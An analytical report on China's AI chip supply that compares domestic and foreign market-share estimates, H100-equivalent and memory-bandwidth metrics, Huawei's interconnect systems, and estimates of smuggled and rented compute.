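Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin supply many of their chips to their parent companies. A shipment count can include these chips, but a count of open-market sales excludes them, and a revenue estimate has to use an assumed price because no outside buyer paid for them.

IDC credits the two firms with 381,000 cards in 2025. Removing all these cards from the market lowers the domestic share from 41% to 35%. The same adjustment for the first half of 2026 lowers it from 64% to 60%. Both firms also have outside customers, so excluding only in-house chips would lower the share by less.

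The domestic share also depends on whether the analyst excludes in-house chips from both the domestic count and the total. TrendForce forecasts that domestic suppliers will have 56% of the 2026 market and in-house chips 23%. Excluding in-house chips from the market gives a domestic share of 73%. The 56% figure includes them in the total but doesn't count them as Chinese, so quoting it as the domestic share in effect treats Alibaba's chips as foreign.

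### Forecasts that assumed an open border

Some published shares depended on import approvals that came late or never came. Bernstein's July 2025 model included $10.5 billion of recovered H20 sales, almost none of which happened. Removing those sales and leaving the rest of the model unchanged raises Chinese vendors' share of supply from 40–44% to 55–61%.

That is close to Bernstein's later estimate, which gives Nvidia about 40% and so leaves Chinese vendors at most 60%. Most of the change between Bernstein's July and 2026 figures could therefore come from sales that Nvidia never made, without any extra output from Chinese factories.

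### How many chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Published figures for Huawei's AI chip shipments run from 200,000 to about 812,000. The low end comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which gave a range of 200,000 to 300,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used that range in an analysis that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's AI chip capabilities still pale in comparison to American silicon* summarises. IDC published the high figure after the year had ended. DIGITIMES' figure of 900,000 high-end Chinese chips implies that Huawei shipped about 450,000, if it made half of them.

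Later evidence favours the high figure, at least for chips shipped. IDC's newer data, as reported by 凤凰网, show that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, already more than the low estimate for the whole year. It then shipped about 500,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. IDC could be consistently wrong, but prices also support its count. Excluding the missing H20 sales, Bernstein's model gives a market of about $27 billion in 2025, and Huawei's 40% of that is about $11 billion. If Huawei shipped 250,000 chips, it would have charged about $44,000 each, more than a B300 costs, whereas 812,000 chips would give a more believable price of $13,500.

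A mix-up between dies and packages can't explain the difference on its own. Even 300,000 two-die chips contain only 600,000 dies.

The low estimate could still be roughly right for the number of chips that Huawei could make from SMIC's dies. The Council on Foreign Relations based its case largely on SMIC's low yields, while the teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC. If SMIC's output was enough for 250,000 chips, Huawei needed other dies for the remaining 560,000 or so, and as many as 1.1 million dies if all of those chips were 910Cs. A figure near 800,000 is the better estimate of what Huawei sold, but it is probably too high for what China manufactured.

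### The 90% forecast

The highest widely cited domestic share for 2026 is TrendForce's 10 August forecast of "nearly 90%", which covers only high-end AI chips. Eight days later, Tom's Hardware ran a headline giving Chinese accelerators 90% of the whole domestic market.

TrendForce's public summary does not define "high-end" or specify whether the share is of chips, servers or money. It describes a shift towards "domestic GPUs + proprietary ASICs". An ASIC is a chip designed for a narrow set of tasks, and "proprietary" most likely means the internet companies' own designs, so the 90% probably includes chips that Alibaba and Baidu make for themselves.

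DIGITIMES counts 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips for 2026. If AMD supplies 160,000 more, as in 2025, and Nvidia supplies 100,000 H200s, the domestic share is roughly 89%, leaving out all other Nvidia cards. The H200 figure assumes about 10,000 for each of the ten Chinese buyers Washington approved, which is what several of them had received, according to AsiaOne. Applying TrendForce's slower growth rate of 83% to DIGITIMES's base of 0.9 million gives a domestic share of 86%. "Nearly 90%" is therefore believable for high-end chips that entered China legally, and it is compatible with IDC's 64%, which covers a much broader market.

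The forecast also depended on whether Beijing allowed H200 imports. TrendForce wrote that H200 shipments into China "remain highly uncertain". If the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong had entered, the reconstructed domestic share would have dropped from 89% to 71% without any change in Chinese production.

### Questions to ask of any quoted share

- What is the weakest product in the count? If the source can't name it, workstation cards may be in the foreign total and small inference cards in the Chinese one.
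- Is it a share of chips, servers or money? News stories often write "market share" without saying, and the table of Bernstein's and IDC's figures above shows Huawei at both 20% and 40% for the same year.
- Does "domestic" include chips that internet companies design for their own use? If not, check that they are missing from the total as well.
- Had the period ended when the firm made the estimate? If not, look for what it assumed about H20 or H200 imports.
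- Who calculated the number? The publication that printed it may have taken it from another firm, or credited the wrong one.
- Which market is it a share of? DIGITIMES's April forecast gives Huawei more than 50% of the Chinese market and all Chinese vendors together about 13% of the world market.
- How many chips does the share imply? Multiply it by the market total, then compare the result with the vendors' revenue. A price of $600 or $44,000 per chip is a sign that the two numbers describe different things.

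## How is the quality of an AI chip put into a number?

To weight the domestic share by computing power, an analyst has to score each type of chip. The usual score is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which anyone can calculate from published specifications. But it leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, and ranking chips by those can give a very different order.

### H100-equivalents

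Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the largest chip designers, uses this definition, which ChinaTalk adopted for its own tally:

H100e = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. "Peak" means the speed with every arithmetic unit busy, which real work never quite reaches. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the zeros in specially prepared data, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting "sparse" speed, which can be twice as high. Dividing a sparse figure by the H100's dense one could wrongly double a chip's score.

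"8-bit" refers to the number format. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Using fewer bits makes a model's weights less precise, but they take up less memory. A chip's peak speed also usually doubles each time the number of bits halves. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training and inference.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.51 H100-equivalents (H100e), so on paper two 950DTs equal about one H100.

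Because the Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, the 8-bit format now common in AI, Epoch AI instead divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second. Most sources rate the 910C at 780 to 800 trillion, which gives about 0.8 H100e. This ratio overstates the 910C's relative speed on FP8 models. An H100 runs them at 1,979 trillion operations per second, while a 910C that has to fall back on 16-bit arithmetic reaches at most 800 trillion, or 0.4 of an H100.

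American export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20's total processing performance is 2,368, so its 8-bit speed is 2,368 ÷ 8 = 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e.

Scores for Chinese chips are less certain, because their makers publish less and the reported figures conflict. Epoch AI collected several figures for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. An 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second gives 0.26 H100e, a total processing performance of 4,493 gives 0.28, and a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations per second gives 0.35. Epoch AI uses 0.26. Using the 16-bit figure instead would raise the estimate of Cambricon's computing power by about a third for the same number of chips.

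Even chips with the same product name may differ in speed. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis study, Shan and Patel (2026) found many versions of the 950PR and 950DT, with different numbers of working cores and different amounts of memory. Some versions may exist only for testing, but Huawei also sorts imperfect chips into grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. Multiplying all 950 shipments by 0.51 therefore probably overstates their computing power somewhat.

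### Nine chips compared

Most of the specifications below come from Epoch AI and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second. The last column, bandwidth-equivalent, is a chip's memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read its memory) divided by the H100's.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s | H100e | Bandwidth-equivalent |
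|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | – | 64 | 1.6 | about 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 750–800 | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | – | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
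| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The B200 and B300 run about 10% faster in Nvidia's large rack systems, which raises their score to 2.5.

The H20 has the lowest H100e score, less than a third of the 950DT's, but it matches the 950DT's bandwidth and exceeds the H100's. The H200 and H100 have the same H100e, although the H200 has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster. Huawei's newer 950 scores lower than the older 910C, although the 950DT version has more memory and 25% more bandwidth. The 950 does arithmetic faster than the 910C only in the 4-bit format or in FP8, which the 910C can't handle natively.

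Epoch AI points out that the 950PR has about the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card. An analyst who excludes Nvidia's workstation cards from the market for being too weak therefore needs another reason to include the 950PR.

The gap between the leading Nvidia and Huawei chips also depends on the measure. The per-dollar figures below use Epoch AI's prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT.

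| Measure | B300 as a multiple of the 950DT |
|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 6.75 |
| 8-bit speed | 4.5 |
| 4-bit speed per dollar | 3.4 |
| Memory size | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 1 |

The tie in the last row depends on uncertain prices. Huawei has published no price for the 950DT, and the $20,000 is Epoch AI's assumption. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would deliver 50% more bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI's price estimates for Nvidia's chips suggest that a B300 in a rack system may cost up to $49,000. At that price, a $20,000 950DT would deliver about 20% more bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

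### Why the job changes the ranking

A rough calculation shows how much arithmetic speed and bandwidth each matter. A model with 60 billion weights in an 8-bit format fills 60 gigabytes of memory. For each token (a word or part of a word), the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 120 billion operations in total.

In prefill, arithmetic sets the pace:

prefill time = 120 billion × tokens in the prompt ÷ operations per second

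In decode for a single user, bandwidth does, because the chip reads all 60 gigabytes for every token:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 60 gigabytes

| Chip | Prefill, 10,000-token prompt | Decode, one user |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.2 seconds | 27 tokens per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.2 seconds | 67 tokens per second |
| H20 | 4.1 seconds | 67 tokens per second |
| H100 | 0.6 seconds | 56 tokens per second |
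| H200 | 0.6 seconds | 80 tokens per second |
| B300 | 0.3 seconds | 133 tokens per second |

These are upper limits at rated speed, but the pattern holds in practice. The H100 processes the prompt nearly seven times as fast as the H20 but generates the answer more slowly than the H20 does.

Commercial services answer many users at once, which makes arithmetic more important. The chip can read each weight once and use it for every user's next token, so each added user increases the arithmetic but not the time spent reading weights. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 users on an H20 and nearly 300 on an H100, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45. Each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which favors the H20 and raises the number of users at which the H100 overtakes it.

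According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the investor Wing VC, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chips, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. H100e therefore increasingly overstates how much newer chips improve decode.

A better score would combine several specifications. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure makes a large difference even to worldwide totals. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

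H100e is a reasonable measure for training and prefill, but bandwidth-equivalents are better for decode with few users per chip. Weighting the domestic share by H100e gives the H20 almost no weight, though Chinese companies bought well over a million of them, largely for inference. The share is therefore worth calculating both ways.

### Links between chips

Two 950DTs match an H100 only if they can share a job without spending much time waiting for each other's data.

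Chip designers group chips into "scale-up domains", where the links between chips are much faster than in an ordinary data-centre network. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect 8,192 Ascend 950DTs.

| | NVL72 with B300s | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
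|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Rated speed, H100e | 180 | 300 | 4,100 |
| Memory, TB | 21 | 49 | 1,152 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 576 | 1,229 | 32,800 |
| Link speed per chip, one way, TB/s | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Can all chips send at full speed at once? | Yes | Yes | No |

CloudMatrix has more total computing speed, memory and bandwidth than the NVL72, but it uses more than five times as many chips. By Blablová and Rahman's power ratings, those chips together draw about three times as much electricity as the NVL72's for 1.7 times the computing speed. Each chip's link is also less than half as fast as an NVL72 chip's.

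The SuperPoD's 8,192 chips are harder to compare with the 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 because of how the network is built. Nvidia's network is "non-blocking", which means every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips are receiving it. Engineers check this by dividing the system in half and working out how much data one half can send to the other. In an NVL72, the 36 chips in one half can send 0.9 terabytes per second each, and the links between the halves can carry the full total of about 32 terabytes per second.

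To pass the same test, the SuperPoD would need links that carry 4,096 terabytes per second from one half to the other. Huawei cannot build this, in Epoch AI's judgment, so it connects the chips in a hierarchy instead. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic.

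Suppose that every chip sends equal amounts of data to all the others. Less than 1% of it would stay within the sending chip's rack, and seven-eighths would have to cross from one pod to another. If the links between pods could carry only 0.1 terabytes per second for each chip (an invented figure, because Huawei has not published the real one), each chip could send just 0.11 terabytes per second in total, about a ninth of its rating. Huawei's advertised total of 16 petabytes per second is the number of chips multiplied by the 2 terabytes per second that each can send and receive combined, so it doesn't show how much the shared links between them can carry.

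Nvidia's advantage also ends outside the rack, where the speed per chip drops to 0.1 terabytes per second. For jobs that need thousands of chips, both companies' customers have to keep most traffic local. If Huawei's links between pods carry more than 0.1 terabytes per second per chip, the SuperPoD would have faster long-distance connections per chip than a row of NVL72s. But each B300 does 4.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950DT, so the Nvidia system needs far fewer chips for the same job, and more of the communication fits inside a rack.

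### Software and reliability

Programmers control an AI chip through a software platform, which translates their code into instructions for the chip and supplies fast, ready-made routines, called kernels, for common calculations. Nvidia's platform is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Blablová and Rahman date CANN to 2019, twelve years after CUDA, while Epoch AI dates CANN's first release to 2018.

Good software can matter more than a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests of Nvidia's GB300 rack, which contains 72 B300s, at about 35 tokens per second per user. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. H100e would be the same in both tests, although the output differed nearly fivefold.

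Opinions differ on how mature CANN is. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that developers often found it unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to major customers to help them move their code from CUDA. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind. But Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

Timing may explain part of this disagreement. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises Epoch AI's assessment, came out on 24 September 2026. Six days later, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software tools, which Shan and Patel then examined. Moving code from CUDA should also be easier now, because the 950's hardware, unlike that of earlier Ascends, supports CUDA's way of organising parallel work. But DeepSeek has unusually skilled engineers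 and works closely with Huawei, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary customer would find CANN easy to use.

Measurements of Huawei's 910C show how uncertain the combined effect of hardware and software is. DeepSeek found that the chip reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, or 593 trillion operations per second, which would be nearly 80% of the 910C's own rating. But they also cite tests in which a real H100 reached only 700 to 750 trillion. If DeepSeek compared the 910C with a real H100, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its rating. In that case, the 910C's H100e of 0.8 overstates its real performance by a third.

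Rated speed also doesn't account for breakdowns, which become more frequent as a system grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once every five years. An NVL72 would then lose a chip about every 25 days, a CloudMatrix 384 every five days and a SuperPoD every five hours. Matching the SuperPoD's rated speed would take about 1,640 of Nvidia's B300s, and one would fail roughly every 27 hours. Huawei's customers would therefore have five times as many failures for the same computing power, even with equally reliable chips. Huawei's optical links make this worse, because they fail more often than the copper cables inside Nvidia's rack.

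### Can a larger system make up for weaker chips?

Huawei aims to compete with whole systems rather than single chips. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao argues that the links between chips matter more to Huawei's plan than the performance of any single chip. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk similarly argues that Huawei is redesigning the connections rather than "stacking weak chips" on an ordinary network.

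This approach should particularly suit mixture-of-experts models, a common type that has many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In a large domain, an operator can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips exchange a great many messages, and Huawei says that 96% of these are only two bytes long. When messages are that small, how many a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its link.

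Google's experience also suggests that a network can be useful without being non-blocking. Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips. It connects up to 9,216 of them in one system, and communication speed there also depends on where the chips sit. But Google has designed its chips, network and software together for about a decade, and Huawei has yet to show that it can do the same at this size.

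The most striking result for Huawei so far comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company that released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) reports that M4 produced 1,589 tokens per second on each Huawei 950DT while serving every user at 100 tokens per second. That was three times the output of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300, even though the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's arithmetic speed.

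The comparison changes the model as well as the chip, so it can't show which chip is better. For each token, M4 uses only 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion weights and almost none of the earlier text. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, reports that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. This design would presumably speed up a model on Nvidia's chips too.

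M4's result supports the case against ranking chips by H100e alone. At two operations per weight for each token, 1,589 tokens per second requires about 210 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifth of the 950DT's 8-bit rating. This excludes the work of relating each new token to earlier text, which M4's design keeps small. The chip therefore had unused arithmetic capacity, and a processor with twice the H100e but the same memory and links would probably have produced few extra tokens.

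Chris McGuire, a former US State Department official, accepts most of the argument for larger systems but thinks it overlooks the central problem of chip supply. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says that American government analysts assumed China could combine its chips without any loss of performance. But connecting chips adds no computing power, and each SuperPoD uses 8,192 of them. Better links can bring China's actual computing power closer to its total in H100e, but they can't raise that total, which depends on how many chips Chinese suppliers can make.

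Little is known about how much of the rated total Huawei's customers get in practice. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR, but tests of one chip are a poor guide to how thousands perform together, and the SuperPoD is too new to have a public track record. Chinese developers also disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models in early May 2026 and found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, whose published documents mention training on Ascend chips. A fair test would run the same model on a SuperPoD and on Nvidia racks with equal total H100e, with software tuned for each system and the same speed per user. Until someone publishes such a test, total H100e is best treated as an upper limit on what Huawei's systems deliver, and they probably fall further below their rating than Nvidia's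 do.

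## How does the domestic share change when chips are weighted by computing power?

Chinese companies supplied 55% of the AI chips in ChinaTalk's tally of China's legal supply, and 66% of the rated computing power. Nvidia's best chips are several times as fast as Huawei's, but most of the Nvidia chips China bought legally were the much weaker H20, so weighting by computing power raises the domestic share. Counting smuggled chips lowers the weighted share to about 50%, and also counting chips rented abroad lowers it to about 32%.

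### From chips to H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk's count, published in April 2026, covers the stock of chips China has bought since about 2020 and excludes the H200s that arrived later in 2026. It lists the number of chips of each model and their total computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), so anyone can redo the calculation. The scores per chip below are those totals divided by the chip counts.

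| Chip or maker | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 71,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 27,000 |
| Five smaller Chinese firms | 195,000 | 0.19 | 37,000 |
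| All Chinese chips | 2,445,000 | 0.37 | 904,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 0.32 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 0.62 | 22,000 |
| All legal foreign chips | 1,966,000 | 0.24 | 463,000 |

The two shares follow directly:

share of chips = 2,445,000 ÷ (2,445,000 + 1,966,000) = 55%

share of H100e = 904,000 ÷ (904,000 + 463,000) = 66%

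The H20 makes up 76% of the legal foreign chips but less than half of their computing power. The H800, which Nvidia could sell for only about a year, makes up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the computing power.

ChinaTalk gives 90% ranges of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for the Chinese chips and 395,000 to 570,000 for the legal imports. Pairing the low end of each range with the high end of the other gives a weighted domestic share of 50% to 74%, although both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. If none of the A100s still worked, the domestic share would be 58% by number and 69% by computing power.

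A bigger omission is Nvidia's cheaper cards. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China in 2025 alone, more than ChinaTalk's total for legal foreign chips over about five years. ChinaTalk evidently counts only data-centre accelerators. Adding a million workstation cards would lower the domestic share by chip count from 55% to 45%. The effect on the weighted share would depend on which cards were added.

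### What decides the direction

Weighting chips by computing power raises the domestic share because the average Chinese chip provides 0.37 H100e, 1.57 times the foreign average of 0.235. Each side's best chip affects the result only through that side's average, and one popular model can be enough to change which average is higher.

In ChinaTalk's count, weighting raises the domestic share almost entirely because of the 910C, which accounts for 27% of the Chinese chips and 55% of their computing power. Without it, the domestic share would be 48% by number and 47% by computing power. The Chinese chips that Huawei didn't design average 0.17 H100e, barely more than the H20.

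The whole increase from 55% to 66% depends on the 910C, whose score is doubtful. Halving that score to reflect the chip's slower speed on FP8 models lowers the weighted share to 59%.

### The same chips by memory bandwidth

Counting memory bandwidth, which is the H20's strength, instead of arithmetic reverses the result.

The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, so the 1.5 million H20s together provide about 6.0 million terabytes per second. Huawei's 910Bs (1.6 terabytes per second each) and 910Cs (3.2 each) together provide 3.0 million. Comparable figures are harder to find for the 1.2 million chips from other Chinese firms. If each of them matches the 910B, which is probably generous because on average they do arithmetic only half as fast, the Chinese total is 5.0 million, still less than the H20s alone provide.

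At a cautious 2 terabytes per second for each remaining foreign chip, the foreign total is 6.9 million terabytes per second and the domestic share is 42%. The domestic share would reach half only if chips from Chinese firms other than Huawei averaged more than 3.2 terabytes per second, which is faster than a 910C.

So Chinese companies supplied about two-thirds of the arithmetic in the legal stock and two-fifths of the memory bandwidth.

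### Adding a million H200s

The H200 is strong on both measures, scoring 1 H100e with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Ten approved buyers could each purchase a reported maximum of 100,000 H200s under the US licences, so China could have bought roughly a million at most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the cap as 75,000 per customer, which would lower the total to 750,000. The table adds H200s to ChinaTalk's legal stock and leaves the Chinese chips unchanged.

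| H200s added | Domestic share of chips | Domestic share of H100e | Domestic share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 66% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 54% | 62% | 40% |
| 420,000 | 51% | 51% | 36% |
| 600,000 | 49% | 46% | 34% |
| 1 million | 45% | 38% | 30% |

With 420,000 H200s, the average foreign chip is as powerful as the average Chinese one, so weighting by H100 equivalents (H100e) doesn't change the domestic share. With more H200s, weighting lowers it. A million H200s would cut the domestic share of chips by 10 percentage points and the domestic share of computing power by 28.

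These quantities are realistic. According to IFP, an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. The roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong in November would, if delivered, have reduced Chinese chips to less than half of the legal stock on every measure in the table. Deliveries were much smaller, probably around 100,000, so the table's row for that quantity is closest to what happened.

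### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the most powerful chips, so even a modest number of smuggled chips can greatly change the weighted share. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought in 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the corresponding number of chips as 378,000, which would be 8% of all the chips in China but a quarter of the computing power. Including them lowers the domestic share of chips from 55% to 51% and the domestic share of H100e from 66% to 50%. The domestic share of bandwidth falls from 42% to about 38%, assuming the smuggled chips have the H100's bandwidth on average.

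Nobody has a record of the total, so analysts estimate it with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each unknown input a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every input and calculates the total. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 of these trials. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. The simulation shows how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it doesn't test whether the chosen ranges are right.

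ChinaTalk started with a model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). The model multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For example, 75 sellers averaging 1,900 chips each would sell about 140,000, which was the model's median for 2024. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e, but CNAS had assumed that about a third were the weaker A100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. Correcting this would raise the domestic share by about a percentage point.

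ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because prosecutors alleged a scheme involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. The revision changed the domestic share by only 2 points.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first starts from public allegations that chips went missing or were sent on to China, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts the allegations because most have not been tested in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators and reporters have found a quarter of the total, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud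 are around 25% to 33%. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

The second estimate uses sellers and sales volumes, as CNAS did, and adds an allowance for chips that buyers obtain outside the grey market. Its median is about 700,000. The combined figure is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is narrower than either of the two it combines (180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million), because averaging two sets of random draws cancels out some of their spread. The narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But both estimates rely heavily on what journalists happened to find, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined range.

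The two organisations' estimates are closer for the number of chips than for computing power. Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its figure in H100 equivalents is 46% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. The Financial Times supported this assumption that year when it found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most in demand on the grey market and the easiest to get.

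Trade records provide some evidence independent of these models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's table of smuggling cases, the difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. If the difference consists of smuggled chips, this one route accounts for about as much computing power as the low end of ChinaTalk's range for all smuggled chips, and the total is very likely higher than that.

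The power-based estimate given earlier of 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips in China is higher still. At Epoch AI's average of 1.4 H100e per chip, it would put the domestic share between 32% and 37%. But it includes chips that arrived in 2026, while most of the Chinese total covers chips only up to the end of 2025 or earlier.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's count cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second). If those are 16-bit operations, the figure equals 1.6 million H100e, about halfway between ChinaTalk's totals with and without smuggled chips. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million, less than ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips alone. The reader didn't specify the number format, so the figure is weak support at best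 for ChinaTalk's totals.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's median for this is 1.03 million H100e, more than it attributes to any other source, including China's own chipmakers. Adding it takes the total to 2.8 million H100e and the domestic share to 32%. (ChinaTalk's separate estimate from the demand side also came to about 2.8 million.)

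This is another simulation, built from individual data centres. The largest input is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle operates for ByteDance. Other inputs cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, with ranges based partly on tender documents. A final multiplier allows for unreported deals, but probably no one can estimate it well.

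King instead sets upper and lower bounds on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Removing the capacity that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and King estimates that about 9 million of this is available for anyone to rent. That is the upper bound, which assumes that Chinese companies rented all of it. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to this.

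The two estimates are compatible, since ChinaTalk's range starts at 600,000. They aren't independent, though, because both depend on press reports about the same few large projects. The size of those projects also changes quickly. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e per B300, that is about 600,000 H100e from one cluster, nearly as much as King's lower bound for all rentals.

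The next table gives the domestic share for each estimate. The first two rows add smuggled chips to the legal stock. The last two use ChinaTalk's median for smuggling and also add rented computing power.

| Estimate | Low | Median | High | Domestic share at low, median and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, ChinaTalk | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1.3 million | 58%, 50%, 33% |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | 55%, 45%, 30% |
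| Rented, ChinaTalk | 600,000 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | 37%, 32%, 25% |
| Rented, King | 670,000 | – | 9 million | 36%, –, 8% |

Counting smuggled chips lowers the weighted domestic share of 66% by at least 8 points, even using the low estimate for smuggling. The best available estimate of the domestic share of chips physically in China is 45% to 50%, with a possible range of 30% to 58%.

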